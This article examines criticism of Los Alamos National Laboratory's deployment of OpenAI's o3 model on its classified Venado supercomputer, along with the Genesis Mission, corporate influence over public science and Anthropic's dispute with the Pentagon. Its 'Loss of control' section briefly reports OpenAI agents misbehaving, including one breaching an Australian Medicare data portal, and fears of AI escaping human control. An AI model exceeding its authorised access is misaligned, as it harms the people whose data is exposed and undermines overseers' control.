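# Criticism of Los Alamos National Laboratory's partnerships with OpenAI and other AI companies

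## What Los Alamos agreed with OpenAI, and who objects

Los Alamos National Laboratory is a US government laboratory in northern New Mexico that designs and maintains nuclear weapons. J. Robert Oppenheimer's scientists built the first atomic bombs there in secret during the Second World War, and the laboratory now also does research in medicine, energy and basic physics. In January 2025 it agreed with OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, to install OpenAI's models on its Venado supercomputer. By the end of August 2025 one of those models was running there on a classified network, which has no link to the internet and lets people with security clearances work with secret data. Disarmament groups, arms-control scholars, local residents and some AI researchers object, though much of their criticism is about the laboratory's wider expansion into AI, or federal policy, rather than the OpenAI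 agreement itself.

### The laboratory and its weapons work

The federal government owns Los Alamos, and a contractor, Triad National Security, runs it for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons. The OpenAI agreement also covers scientists at the NNSA's two other weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore near San Francisco and Sandia in Albuquerque.

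Much of what the public knows about the installation comes from one Vox report, Joshua Keating's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (2026), which describes a tour of the laboratory in January 2026 and interviews with its weapons, computing and AI staff. Officials did not let Keating question the model, so his account of how people use it relies on what staff told him. The article discloses that Vox's parent company has a partnership agreement with OpenAI.

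The laboratory's central task is stockpile stewardship, which means keeping existing nuclear weapons safe and working through simulation and experiment, without explosive tests. The United States stopped nuclear testing in 1992, after more than 1,000 tests since 1945, but its warheads continue to age. Scientists measure changes in old parts, add them to a computer simulation of the weapon, check the simulation against records of the historical tests, and use the result to judge whether the weapon would still work. Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, told Keating that staff can give a simulated weapon any defect they like and "blow it up 1000 different ways".

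Los Alamos has also resumed making plutonium pits, the explosive cores of nuclear weapons, as part of a national modernisation programme whose cost Vox puts at $1.7 trillion. People who object to "AI at Los Alamos" may therefore have in mind its use in maintaining old warheads, in making new ones, or in cancer research.

### From a biology study to a classified supercomputer

Los Alamos National Laboratory (2024) announced its first project with OpenAI on July 10, 2024. The joint study would evaluate whether a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, could help people with hands-on laboratory tasks that bear on biological threats. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, described the purpose as advancing research "while also understanding and mitigating risks". Half a year after this evaluation was announced, the laboratory was preparing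 to use an OpenAI product for national security research.

OpenAI announced the second agreement on January 30, 2025, at a Washington meeting attended by its chief executive Sam Altman, members of Congress and representatives of the Trump administration, according to Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* (2025). OpenAI's *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) said the company would work with Microsoft to put o1 or another o-series model on Venado. The o-series are reasoning models, which work through a problem in intermediate steps before they answer. Researchers from Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia would share the model.

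The laboratory and OpenAI described the purpose differently. Thom Mason, the laboratory's director, spoke of new technologies "to preserve America's security", and Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) said that Venado would move to a classified network. OpenAI did not mention the move and presented Venado as a machine for materials science, renewable energy and astrophysics. It listed uses such as treating disease and protecting the power grid before turning to the laboratories' nuclear security programme, which it described as "reducing the risk of nuclear war and securing nuclear materials and weapons worldwide". Neither party mentioned designing or maintaining American warheads.

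OpenAI made the nuclear work conditional on "careful and selective review of use cases" and on AI safety advice from its researchers who hold security clearances. This condition is the most important safeguard in the public terms, but it is vague. OpenAI did not say who would review the use cases or whether the company could refuse one that the laboratory wanted. Neither side's announcement gave a price or an end date.

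OpenAI delivered the model weights of o3, a newer model in the same series, in May 2025. According to Keating, OpenAI's people arrived at Los Alamos with an armed escort, carrying the weights in locked metal briefcases. Model weights are the numbers learned in training that make up an AI model. They were guarded because anyone who has them can run the model without OpenAI's servers.

On August 28, 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that o3 was running on Venado and that the machine had moved to its classified network "earlier this year". Vox dates the move to August and reports that scientists first used the model for a wide range of other research. The dates are hard to reconcile exactly, but both accounts describe a move to the classified network, which the laboratory says was always the plan.

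By then the official list of uses had changed, and the laboratory now named the study of plutonium ageing and of safeguards against biological threats. Teresa Robbins, the NNSA's acting administrator, said the agency was using its computing power for "analyzing diagnostic data, optimizing experimental designs and improving our facility operations". Keating said more bluntly that Venado went onto the secure network so that scientists could use it for weapons research. Mike Lang, who directs the laboratory's National Security AI Office, told Keating that AI analysis of the secret data might also help to make weapon components cheaper, easier and safer to manufacture, which goes beyond checking that old weapons still work.

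The laboratory had announced the classified network at the outset, so it would be unfair to call this a concealed change of plan. But OpenAI's description in January gave readers a poor idea of what the machine was for by August, and the company's later account did little to correct it. *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025) described OpenAI's existing work on Venado in terms of "complex scientific and national research challenges" and did not mention weapons. In December 2025 OpenAI signed a memorandum of understanding with the department. It covers information sharing and leaves specific projects to later agreements, possibly including some under the Genesis Mission, the department's programme to speed up research with AI.

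### How the model runs on a closed network

An AI company ordinarily keeps its model's weights private. Users send questions over the internet to the company's data centre, where the model computes the answers. The company can log what people ask, block some requests and replace the model overnight.

The model's weights are stored on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, and the model runs on Venado's own processors. A scientist types a question at a desktop computer, and both the question and the answer travel over a closed network. Nothing goes out to the internet. From what staff told Keating, using it feels much like using ChatGPT at home. The model keeps everything it learned in training, but it cannot look anything up outside the network, and a newer model has to be brought in, as o3 was.

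This deals fairly well with one worry, that secret questions might end up on a company's servers. It also makes OpenAI's promised review harder, because the company cannot monitor use of the model from its own offices. Any review depends on what the laboratory shows to OpenAI's cleared staff.

It is less clear how much secret material the model can access. Vox says that the chatbot now has access to some of the country's most sensitive nuclear weapons data. Yet Grider showed Keating a store of magnetic tapes holding nuclear data so sensitive that the laboratory keeps it off any accessible network. Keating also writes that AI is now being trained on the results of past nuclear tests, without specifying which systems. A model can read a user's document without any change to its weights. Further training on secret data would change the weights, which might then contain secrets themselves, and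 Keating's account does not establish whether anyone at Los Alamos has trained OpenAI's model this way.

Venado also runs weapon simulations, which are physics programs that calculate how materials behave under extreme heat and pressure. These are separate from language models such as o3, which work with text and computer code. A language model can help a scientist write a simulation program, interpret the output or plan an experiment, but it does not replace the physics calculation.

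### Venado in 2026, and the machines after it

Venado has 2,560 Nvidia chips that combine an ordinary processor with a graphics processor, the type most AI models run on, and 920 with ordinary processors only. It ranked 19th among the world's supercomputers in August 2025 and 22nd when Keating's report appeared. Demand for the OpenAI model was overwhelming from the start, according to Grider, who told Keating, "I was surprised how fast people became dependent on it." Keating gives no number of users. In a 2026 statement marking one year of the partnership, Los Alamos National Laboratory said the laboratories were making more use of "super intelligence" models on Venado. The national laboratories now use that term for what they earlier called AI, not for AI beyond human ability.

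Moving Venado to a classified network cut off a number of unclassified research projects, which Vox gives as a big reason for building two more supercomputers, Mission and Vision. Hewlett Packard Enterprise will build both around Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips. When the laboratory announced them in autumn 2025, it said in a release in the Los Alamos Daily Post that the funding still depended on Congress.

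Mission is the supercomputer intended for weapons work. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) says it is for the "design, assessment, and certification" of the US stockpile, and plans to use it to run detailed three-dimensional weapon simulations alongside "frontier-scale AI models". That phrase indicates the models' size but not whose they will be. The laboratory expects Mission to cut the time needed to get a result from months to days. Brandon Williams, the NNSA's administrator, has promised a larger reduction for both supercomputers, "from months to minutes", in the Department of Energy's *NNSA, LANL Codesign Next-Gen Supercomputers with Tech Partners* (2026).

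Vision is for unclassified work, including energy modelling and biomedical research, and its schedule has slipped. The laboratory originally expected it to be operating in 2027, according to StorageNewsletter's *SC25*, a report on the announcement. By July 2026 the NNSA expected to fully deploy Mission in 2027 and Vision in 2028, according to ExecutiveGov. Keating reported that both machines would start up in the summer of 2026, but the laboratory was expecting a first server with the new Nvidia processor that summer, for a test bed, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Codesign results in powerful technology for Mission and Vision supercomputers* (2026). Vision is therefore due about three years after Venado moved to the weapons programme in 2025, which displaced some open science.

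### Other companies

Los Alamos also works with AI companies other than OpenAI. Nvidia and HPE helped design Venado and are now helping design its successors, and Microsoft is OpenAI's partner in the Venado agreement. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, Meta has led work on a large collection of molecular simulations for training AI models, using software from Los Alamos.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has its best-known weapons-laboratory agreement with Lawrence Livermore rather than Los Alamos. Anthropic's *Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory expands Claude for Enterprise to empower scientists* describes a 2025 deployment to about 10,000 people at Livermore, with nuclear deterrence among the fields it would support. Anthropic has also worked with the NNSA on a classifier, a program that sorts conversations with an AI model by whether they pose a nuclear risk. A critic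 who objects to AI companies working for the weapons laboratories in general would therefore object to Anthropic's work as well as OpenAI's.

### Who objects

Three of the organisations that come up most often predate the AI dispute by decades. The Los Alamos Study Group, a disarmament organisation in Albuquerque, has long campaigned against pit production at the laboratory. Nuclear Watch New Mexico, in Santa Fe, monitors the laboratory's budgets, radioactive waste and environmental reviews. Tri-Valley CAREs (Communities Against a Radioactive Environment) began among residents near Livermore, California, whose laboratory shares Venado with Los Alamos.

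Arms-control scholars study how new technology affects the risk of nuclear war, and they tend to write about nuclear-armed states in general. The AI researchers who object know more about the models than about the weapons. Their concerns include how often the models make mistakes and what happens when people come to rely on them.

Residents have more local grievances. Keating's Vox report cites unnamed critics of a federal plan for a large expansion of the Los Alamos site, which includes another supercomputing complex. They say the plan fails to account for the electricity and water the site would use and for the hazardous waste from making pits. Residents in Michigan have fought a separate computing centre that the laboratory is planning with the University of Michigan. Both disputes are about land, power and water, and could continue even if OpenAI withdrew its model.

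## The objection that AI will speed up nuclear weapons work

One objection to AI at the weapons laboratories is that it will make weapons research faster and cheaper, helping the United States build new warheads as well as maintain old ones, and so feed an arms race. This objection would hold even if the technology worked perfectly. Different groups make different parts of the argument. Tri-Valley CAREs argues that AI will speed up weapons work, but mostly in reference to Livermore. The Los Alamos Study Group argues that the new weapons are unnecessary, but its case is about plutonium and hardly depends on AI.

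### The Los Alamos Study Group's case against the weapons mission

The Los Alamos Study Group does not appear to have taken a public position on the OpenAI agreement. A week after OpenAI announced it, the group gave a talk in Albuquerque about the laboratory's future, published as *Brave New World* (2025). In the talk, the group treated plutonium pit production as the fundamental question and called everything else "more-or-less a distraction". The group can't easily be counted as a critic of ChatGPT, but its case against the laboratory's mission would apply to anything that advances that mission.

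Greg Mello, director of the Los Alamos Study Group, makes that case in his 2025 letters to supporters, the latest of which is *Call for potential volunteers to meet in Santa Fe TOMORROW, noon* (2025). He says that the existing pits work and that the only purpose of the new ones is to let Sentinel, a planned intercontinental missile, carry several warheads instead of one. The group sees this as joining an arms race that can end only in nuclear war or national bankruptcy.

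Mello also estimates that 87% of Los Alamos works directly on nuclear weapons, and calls it "a bomb lab that is trying to become a bomb plant". On that view, a general-purpose research tool at Los Alamos is mostly a weapons tool, even if it also helps cancer patients. But the 87% figure measures the lab's budget rather than use of the model, and scientists outside the weapons programme may be among its heaviest users.

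The same letters give a reason to doubt that a language model will speed up weapons work much. Mello blames the delays in pit production on an old, crowded building, inexperienced staff and managers' politically motivated decisions. A language model would not add floor space. By his count, the NNSA had spent $13 billion on pit production at Los Alamos by August 2025 and had produced one pit. He cites a study requested by Congress in which the Institute for Defense Analyses judged that adding equipment and a second shift in the existing plutonium building would be "very high risk". Los Alamos National Laboratory has since described fiscal year 2026 as its plutonium facility's most productive year.

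So the objection is stronger if the government uses AI for weapons production as well as physics, and some of its plans include this.

### The Genesis Mission's nuclear challenges

The White House launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025. The Department of Energy is to build a shared AI platform from the national laboratories' data and supercomputers, working with universities and private companies. The order compares the programme's urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Vox described Genesis as a $320 million initiative, while *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump's Genesis Mission* (Horwath, 2026) put it at $5 billion by July.

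According to Zhang's *DOE Prepares Scientific Challenges for Genesis Mission* (2026), the Department of Energy published 26 research challenges for the Genesis Mission in February 2026. Sarah Scoles reported in Scientific American that seven of them concern nuclear weapons and national security (*Trump’s Genesis Mission puts AI to work on nuclear weapons*).

The "seven nuclear challenges" are less warlike than the phrase suggests. Three of the challenges Scoles describes involve protecting people from nuclear threats: detecting and responding to an attack, tracing radioactive material to its source, and spotting signs in satellite images and other data that someone is moving dangerous material. Most disarmament groups would presumably want that work done.

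The others concern the American arsenal. One would have AI search the results of classified tests and experiments, and unclassified nuclear research, some of which is still in handwritten notes or on photographic film. Another would use automation to schedule experiments, run them, and adjust them while they are under way. Los Alamos has the kind of facility the department has in mind, where giant X-ray machines film mock weapon materials as they implode. A third would use AI in safety planning at hazardous plants, with the stated aims of "streamlining production" and "removing red tape".

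The challenge that best fits the disarmament groups' fear concerns the handoff from design to production. Different groups design and manufacture nuclear weapons, and the department's declared goal is to speed up weapons modernisation by using AI to connect them more closely.

Los Alamos has a direct part in Genesis. The laboratory's *Department of Energy Genesis Mission funding awarded to seven Los Alamos projects* (2026) lists fusion, nuclear energy, national security and science as the fields the projects will advance. Civilian projects can also contribute to weapons work. Bahrad Sokhansanj of the Institute for Law and AI, who used to work at Livermore, told Scientific American that much of the science the department wants to accelerate is dual use, meaning that it has both civilian and military applications. A particle accelerator built for basic physics can also help researchers learn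 how particles behave inside a weapon.

The OpenAI agreement is separate from Genesis and predates it by about ten months, though the company may later join projects under Genesis. Some complaints about Genesis are unrelated to weapons. Darío Gil, the under secretary who leads the programme, has rejected reports that his office is diverting research funds to Genesis, according to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026).

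### Tri-Valley CAREs on speed and oversight

Tri-Valley CAREs writes about what Genesis will do at Lawrence Livermore, where nuclear weapons activities make up about 89% of the budget request for fiscal year 2027. The group fears that AI will speed up work in the weapons complex while public oversight stays as it is or gets harder. Environmental reviews, public meetings and document requests are already slow. If the laboratories make decisions faster but residents still need just as long to learn of them and object, more weapons work will go ahead without meaningful scrutiny.

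This is a good argument because it needs few assumptions. It depends on AI speeding up the work, which the government itself expects, but not on AI making mistakes or anyone designing a new warhead.

The group also doubts that anyone can cleanly separate Livermore's civilian AI projects from its weapons projects. In July 2026 Livermore said it would lead 10 Genesis projects and join 19 others, on subjects including laser experiments and the precise manufacture of fusion targets. Tri-Valley CAREs points out that these projects use the same staff, models and buildings as weapons research, so money for one may strengthen the other. It asks the department to disclose each project's funding, location, contractors and links to classified programmes before the work starts.

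The group is also concerned about errors. An AI tool drafting a safety plan for a job in a building that contains radioactive material or high explosives might rely on an outdated record or leave out a hazard, and workers may then get the wrong protective equipment. A tool that schedules experiments for speed may ignore maintenance, staffing or the time needed to deal with waste. The group offers no case in which this has happened, but small mistakes in this setting can have serious consequences. In one example from Mello's letters, federal safety inspectors reported in August 2025 that they had found radioactive contamination and broken waste bags in the basement of the Los Alamos plutonium facility, where staff had not followed the rules. AI had no reported role. Although a better plan would not have helped staff who ignored it, a worse one could have increased the danger.

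Tri-Valley CAREs acknowledges that the department and Livermore have promised human oversight and careful validation. It wants them to specify when staff may not use AI, who independently verifies the results, how they record uncertainty and who answers for a bad recommendation. At Los Alamos, the nearest public equivalent is OpenAI's promise to review use cases, which doesn't cover how anyone checks the model's answers once a task is approved.

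### The laboratory's answer: simulation instead of testing

Bob Webster, then the laboratory's deputy director for weapons, told Vox, "They think we're building Skynet; that's not what's going on here at all," referring to the AI system in the *Terminator* films that turns on humanity. His response does not address the disarmament groups' objection, since neither Tri-Valley CAREs nor the Los Alamos Study Group accuses the laboratory of building such a system.

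Webster's better argument is about testing. When he began working on nuclear tests in the 1980s, computers were too primitive to replace the data that an explosion provided. Now, he says, the laboratory runs calculations that he could once "only dream of doing". Staff argue that as long as the country has nuclear weapons, someone must make sure they work. If scientists cannot do that with simulations, the pressure to resume explosive tests will grow. People who oppose nuclear testing have reason to take this seriously, particularly since President Trump raised the subject again on social media.

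A simulation good enough to replace a test for an old warhead can also help someone design a new one. Tri-Valley CAREs describes Livermore's supercomputers as tools for developing new weapons without explosive tests. The laboratories do not really dispute this. Los Alamos National Laboratory says that it "maintains and develops" its defence systems without full-scale tests, and calls all of this work stewardship. It also lists design among the purposes of Mission, the weapons supercomputer that will follow Venado. Calling a particular use of AI "stewardship" therefore does not establish that it is only for maintaining existing weapons.

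### Are safer explosives and cheaper parts upkeep?

Mike Lang of the National Security AI Office has given the most specific public examples of what AI might do for American warheads. He suggested to Vox that AI could make components cheaper, easier and safer to manufacture, and could help find a new high explosive. The explosive might be less reactive, "so you can drop it, and nothing happens", or free of toxic chemicals that endanger the people who handle it.

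A new conventional explosive is a fairly deep improvement to a warhead. The explosive compresses the plutonium pit to start the nuclear reaction, so a warhead with a new one is not quite the warhead that the United States tested. Designers have to show by calculation and non-nuclear experiments that it will still go off. This is design work in the ordinary sense, but it is hard to oppose as a step in an arms race, because an explosive that can survive a fall without detonating does not make the bomb more destructive.

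Cheaper manufacture, by contrast, need not change the weapon, so it could easily pass as maintenance, but it affects how many weapons the government can afford. The Los Alamos Study Group estimates that each pit from Los Alamos will cost between $68 million and $156 million. Lang was speaking of components in general and did not mention pits, but if AI did lower the cost of pits, a future Congress would find it easier to order more.

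The distinction between upkeep and improvement is therefore less useful than both sides tend to assume. For someone worried about an arms race, it matters more whether AI leads to more warheads or gives them new military uses, and a safety improvement may do neither. Lang also only raised possibilities, and the public record contains no example of a warhead that has changed because of something OpenAI's model produced.

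### One more step in computing

Herbert Lin, who studies technology and security at Stanford University's Center for International Security and Cooperation, takes a position between the laboratory and its critics. "AI is just another way of doing computers," he told Scientific American, arguing that AI will have a place everywhere in weapons work because computers already do. He imagines uses ranging from benign, such as checking the grammar of a memo on nuclear policy, to stupid, such as letting AI decide whether to launch. He says that nobody in the military, the National Security Council or weapons procurement is proposing the latter.

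The laboratory's history supports his claim of continuity. In 1943 the physicists Nicholas Metropolis and Richard Feynman held a contest between IBM punch-card machines and a team of people with desk calculators, all working on the same problem. The people kept up for two days and then tired. Los Alamos has bought or built faster machines ever since.

Earlier computers changed nuclear weapons. Los Alamos scientists used ENIAC, an early digital computer, to test whether a thermonuclear weapon was feasible, and their next machine, MANIAC, helped them develop the hydrogen bomb. "One more step in computing" is a fair description of AI, but it should not comfort anyone who regrets where the earlier steps led. Lin refutes the launch scenario but barely weakens the arms-race objection.

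### Reliability and dependence

Lin did, however, warn in Scientific American that many people wrongly think AI is "an oracle that can tell you truth". He was talking mainly about judging whether an attack is happening or about to happen, when leaders may have minutes to decide. Nothing public suggests that the model on Venado has any role in those judgments.

Weapons research allows more time for checking, and some answers are easier to check than others. If a model proposes a new material, chemists can make a sample and test it. If it writes part of a simulation program, physicists can compare the program's results with records of past nuclear tests. Grider, the computing director, would like AI to take over much of the programming: "I hope to hell we can get out of the code business," he told Vox. The test records are a good check on code that simulates an old warhead, but a weaker one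 on code for a warhead with a new explosive, because no such warhead has ever been detonated. An undetected error could matter more as the laboratory moves from maintaining old warheads to designing new ones.

The choice of model also alarmed some people who follow AI safety when they heard about the installation, because o3 tends to state invented answers confidently. They hoped the laboratory would use it only for tasks where someone can verify the result. Staff may well do so, but they have not publicly described their checks in detail.

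Grider's remark about how fast people became dependent on the model is ambiguous. He was describing its popularity, and depending on a popular tool, such as email, is not necessarily harmful. It would be more troubling if scientists were losing the ability to notice when the model is wrong. Earl Lawrence, chief scientist of the National Security AI Office, came closer to this worry when he told Vox that the laboratory must be "intentional" about training the next generation. AI can now do much of the routine work through which junior researchers used to learn their trade. The problem is sharper in weapons work than in most fields because the people who remember real nuclear tests are retiring.

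### Loss of control

Some AI researchers fear that advanced systems could escape human control and cause a catastrophe. They often ask one another for their "p(doom)", the probability they assign to this outcome. Geoff Fairchild, deputy director of the National Security AI Office, told Vox that he does not have one, that he doubts most of his colleagues do, and that they "don't talk about it."

Fairchild's remark is striking from an AI official at a nuclear weapons laboratory, but it was about AI and the fate of the world. He did not say that staff never discuss whether the model on Venado is reliable or secure. The attitude of some of his colleagues is more telling. They compared people who fear AI to the Manhattan Project scientists who worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The comparison only weakly supports their case, because the wartime physicists took that fear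 seriously enough to calculate whether it could happen, and nobody knows how to do the equivalent calculation for advanced AI.

People who worry about AI catastrophe are concerned that the laboratory's use of o3 sets a precedent. Once a weapons laboratory has a routine for bringing in a company's models, it may give a far more capable model the same access without reconsidering whether it should. Most of these critics have not claimed that o3 itself, a 2025 model that scientists consult from their desks on a closed network, could cause a catastrophe.

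Scientists may also begin to use the models to run experiments. Lawrence told Vox he was excited that AI could "start interacting with these experimental facilities", and the Genesis challenge on automated experiments has a similar aim. Unlike a chatbot, an AI system that runs equipment can do damage without a person acting on its bad advice.

OpenAI's record in 2026 shows that this is a practical problem. By mid-October the company had published 19 cases of its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported that one of the company's agents breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June. The Medicare case did not involve Los Alamos, and there is no confirmed link between the laboratory and any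 of the others.

In *Lessons From The Nuclear Age For Today’s ‘Race’ For Artificial Super-Intelligence*, Mark MacInnes worries more about the race to build super-intelligent AI than about the tools Los Alamos has now. MacInnes worked at the laboratory for 37 years, in biological research and nuclear quality assurance. He sees the competition to build machines "far beyond human ability" as a repeat of the nuclear arms race, and says it is already out of control financially. He contrasts those machines with today's AI tools, which he thinks people still understand and control reliably, though the agent incidents suggest that this view is too generous.

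Lang also dislikes arms-race language. He told Vox that it is a mistake to treat AI as a weapon or China as the counterpart of 1940s Germany, and that he would rather copy the Manhattan Project's way of giving scientists from many fields a common goal. But that project began as a race against Germany, and the White House invoked it to convey urgency. MacInnes does propose a way to slow down. He wants the United Nations to develop a system of trust and verification for AI that works better than the Cold War's nuclear treaties, backed by the threat of sanctions or direct action. He expects Los Alamos to help defend against the misuse of AI and does not ask it to give up OpenAI's model.

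## Corporate influence over public science, and the biological risk tests

Some objections to the OpenAI agreement would apply even if Los Alamos did no weapons work. OpenAI decides how to design and train its models and what to charge for them. A public laboratory that comes to rely on those models has no say in those decisions, while OpenAI gains standing, feedback from expert users and allies in government. The laboratory has also tested whether OpenAI's models could help an untrained person do the kind of work needed to make a biological weapon, so it is judging the risks of a product it uses.

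### No longer in the lead

Aric Hagberg, who leads the laboratory's computational sciences division, told Vox that for the first time on a really big scale "we find ourselves not in a leadership role here." Governments used to pay for futuristic research to meet their own needs, and commercial uses came later, as with the internet. With AI, companies built the product first and the weapons laboratories are catching up. Dickman (2025) also writes in *What and Why*, published in the laboratory's magazine, 1663, that private companies lead the world in AI development and that Los Alamos has "complementary goals".

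Private firms have been part of the nuclear weapons programme from the start. During the Manhattan Project, the chemical company DuPont did much of the work of producing plutonium at Hanford, in Washington State. DuPont made what the government had ordered, whereas Los Alamos uses models that OpenAI makes for a mass market, which OpenAI put at more than 400 million people in early 2025.

The laboratory holds the model weights, so OpenAI can't switch the model off remotely. In that respect the laboratory is less dependent than an ordinary customer. Los Alamos also builds its own AI, with Earl Lawrence leading a team of more than 100 data scientists developing models for scientific work. The laboratory depends on OpenAI mostly for newer models. If OpenAI raised the price of the next model or declined to supply it, the laboratory could keep using an ageing one (assuming the agreement allows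 it), turn to a competitor or try to build a replacement. Hagberg's remark suggests that building a replacement would be hard.

### Jason Pruet's case for partnership

Jason Pruet, then director of the laboratory's National Security AI Office, gives the fullest reply in an interview with 1663, published as Dickman's *Q&A with Jason Pruet* (2025). Pruet shares much of the critics' worry. He begins with Vannevar Bush, the science administrator who argued for permanent government support of research after the Second World War. Physics then needed machines that no university could afford, and the weapons laboratories needed the universities' help, so the government paid for giant shared facilities such as the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center.

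Pruet says that government support for big science has been eroding since then. Companies now spend billions on the large machines that AI research requires, and no university has one big enough to run the latest models. He rejects leaving the work to industry because it could lead to "a very different country than the one we've been in", but the companies are so far ahead that he calls partnering with them "the only possible path". He also wants the government to invest in machines that public researchers can use to study AI for the public good.

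This is a good argument for a public supercomputer but a weaker one for the OpenAI agreement, because Pruet does not discuss what terms a public laboratory should insist on when it has only one option.

Later events also weakened his main example. Pruet presented Venado as a way to give universities computing power they could not buy, since it had about 2,500 graphics processors and a typical university had 50 or 100. He named the University of California and the University of Michigan among the partners. The summer before his interview, Nextgov/FCW's *Los Alamos charts a new path on AI research with Venado launch* (2024) had described the machine as serving both public and classified research. Within five months of the interview, Venado was on the classified network and some open projects had lost their access.

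It was the government, however, not OpenAI, that took Venado away from the universities, because it wanted the machine for weapons research. Scientists who lost their computing time have a complaint about federal priorities, and they would have the same complaint if the government had built its own model.

Pruet also explained why Britain, China and France want their own AI systems: "you can't have somebody else control your AI." OpenAI is an American company subject to American law, not a foreign power, but anyone worried about its hold on the laboratory could fairly cite the same remark.

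### What OpenAI gains

OpenAI's benefits from the partnerships are easiest to see in an event it held with the national laboratories on February 28, 2025. About 1,500 scientists at nine laboratories, including Los Alamos, spent the day trying OpenAI's reasoning models on their own research problems. OpenAI's *The First-Ever “Scientist AI Jam Session”* reports more than 4,000 research questions and 20,000 prompts. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Chris Wright, the energy secretary, met scientists at Oak Ridge in Tennessee. Wright compared AI development to the Manhattan Project and called it a race the United States must win.

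Few companies could buy that much attention from so many specialists, or an energy secretary's endorsement. OpenAI was also open about wanting political influence. When it announced the Venado agreement, it wrote that AI was reshaping world politics and called the partnership "a critical opportunity for OpenAI to help guide that transformation".

OpenAI probably learns less from the classified installation, because the company cannot see what scientists type into it. The fear that OpenAI will steer Los Alamos towards or away from research topics is a reasonable inference from the incentives on both sides, but there is no public example of this happening.

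### How much say OpenAI has over military use

OpenAI has loosened its public rules on military work. Until January 2024 its usage policy explicitly banned "military and warfare" uses. The company then removed that phrase but kept a ban on using its products to develop weapons. By August 2024 Microsoft and the data company Palantir had a partnership, centred on OpenAI's GPT-4 model, that offered AI services to defence and intelligence agencies in classified settings, according to Fortune's *OpenAI is quietly pitching its products to the U.S. military* (2024). The agreement with Los Alamos followed in January 2025, and a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million that July.

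OpenAI's announcement did not explain how the company reconciles a ban on developing weapons with partnering with a laboratory that designs them. The promised review of use cases may resolve this conflict if OpenAI's staff with security clearances approve some weapons work and refuse the rest, but the company has not given an example of a use it would refuse.

In February 2026 OpenAI agreed to put its models on the Pentagon's classified network, this time with stated limits. Sam Altman said the agreement prohibits domestic mass surveillance and requires human responsibility for the use of force, according to *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026). Those terms are for the Pentagon, whereas Los Alamos belongs to the Department of Energy. Even if they applied at the laboratory, they would not stop a scientist from using a model to help design a warhead, since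 that involves neither surveillance nor the use of force.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In 2026, Anthropic came into conflict with the Pentagon by insisting on limits to the military's use of its Claude models. The company, which had won a Pentagon contract on the same scale as OpenAI's, wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or to employ weapons without human involvement. The Pentagon wanted access for every lawful purpose. According to a Washington Post account that Salem cites, the argument came to a head over whether the military could use Claude to shoot down a missile heading for the United States in a hypothetical nuclear attack.

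On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months to phase it out, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk". Altman announced OpenAI's own Pentagon deal shortly afterwards. Anthropic went to court, with mixed results. In August a federal judge in California called the Pentagon's action "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026). In September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a second designation, which rests on a different law. That decision supports restrictions on Claude in the military and in contractors' work for the Pentagon (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026).

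The dispute also reached the nuclear laboratories. An NNSA spokesperson told Salem in March that the Department of Energy was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and every use of its technology. *Can your lab still use Claude?* (Buntz, 2026) reported that federally funded laboratories did not know whether they could keep using Claude without risking their government work. Scientists who had built their work around Claude faced this uncertainty because the government cut off Anthropic, so depending on a private supplier can be a risk even when the supplier does not exploit that dependence.

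Some critics of these deals fear that companies have too much control, and others that they are too compliant. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's undersecretary for research and engineering, raised the first concern in a post quoted in Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026), writing that the department would "not bend to whims of any one for-profit tech company". He argued that law and policy already barred the uses Anthropic objected to, and that "you have to trust your military to do the right thing". Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, raises the second. She thinks some leading companies are far too cavalier about putting their models into high-risk settings, according to the institute's *How AI safety took a backseat to military money*.

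Both sides have a point. An unelected company should not set defence policy, but a company that will supply anything lawful is no safeguard against a government that misuses its product. The Anthropic case is also less relevant to Los Alamos than it first seems. Anthropic's two limits did not rule out nuclear weapons research, and the company was already supplying Livermore, so a disarmament campaigner would see little difference between the two suppliers.

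### Khlaaf on companies judging their own products

Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, wants somebody independent to assess the risks. Her most direct criticism concerns Pentagon contracts under which AI companies were to forecast the dangers of their own future products. AI Now Institute's *AI giants work hand in hand with the Pentagon, contracts reveal* excerpts her interview with The Intercept, in which she said that relying on companies to report those dangers is a conflict of interest. OpenAI's agreement with Los Alamos, which she was not discussing, has the same weakness, because the company's own researchers are to advise on the safe use of its model.

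Her longest work on the nuclear sector, *Fission for Algorithms* (Guerra and Khlaaf, 2025), is mostly about civilian power. Guerra and Khlaaf criticize proposals to have language models draft the safety documents that nuclear plants need for a licence. They argue that writing these documents is meant to make the people responsible for a plant understand its dangers, so having a model write them defeats the purpose, even if the text reads well. Reviewers, they add, also tend to trust a machine's output too readily. They cite NASA researchers who found no substantiated evidence that language models can properly produce this kind of safety argument.

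That criticism applies well to any hazardous building at Los Alamos, and to the Genesis plan to use AI in safety planning. Some of the supporting evidence is weaker. Guerra and Khlaaf compare the 95 to 99 per cent reliability expected of nuclear systems with a 2024 test in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic answered fewer than half of a set of factual questions correctly. A quiz score does not measure the reliability of a safety system, and the models tested are now old.

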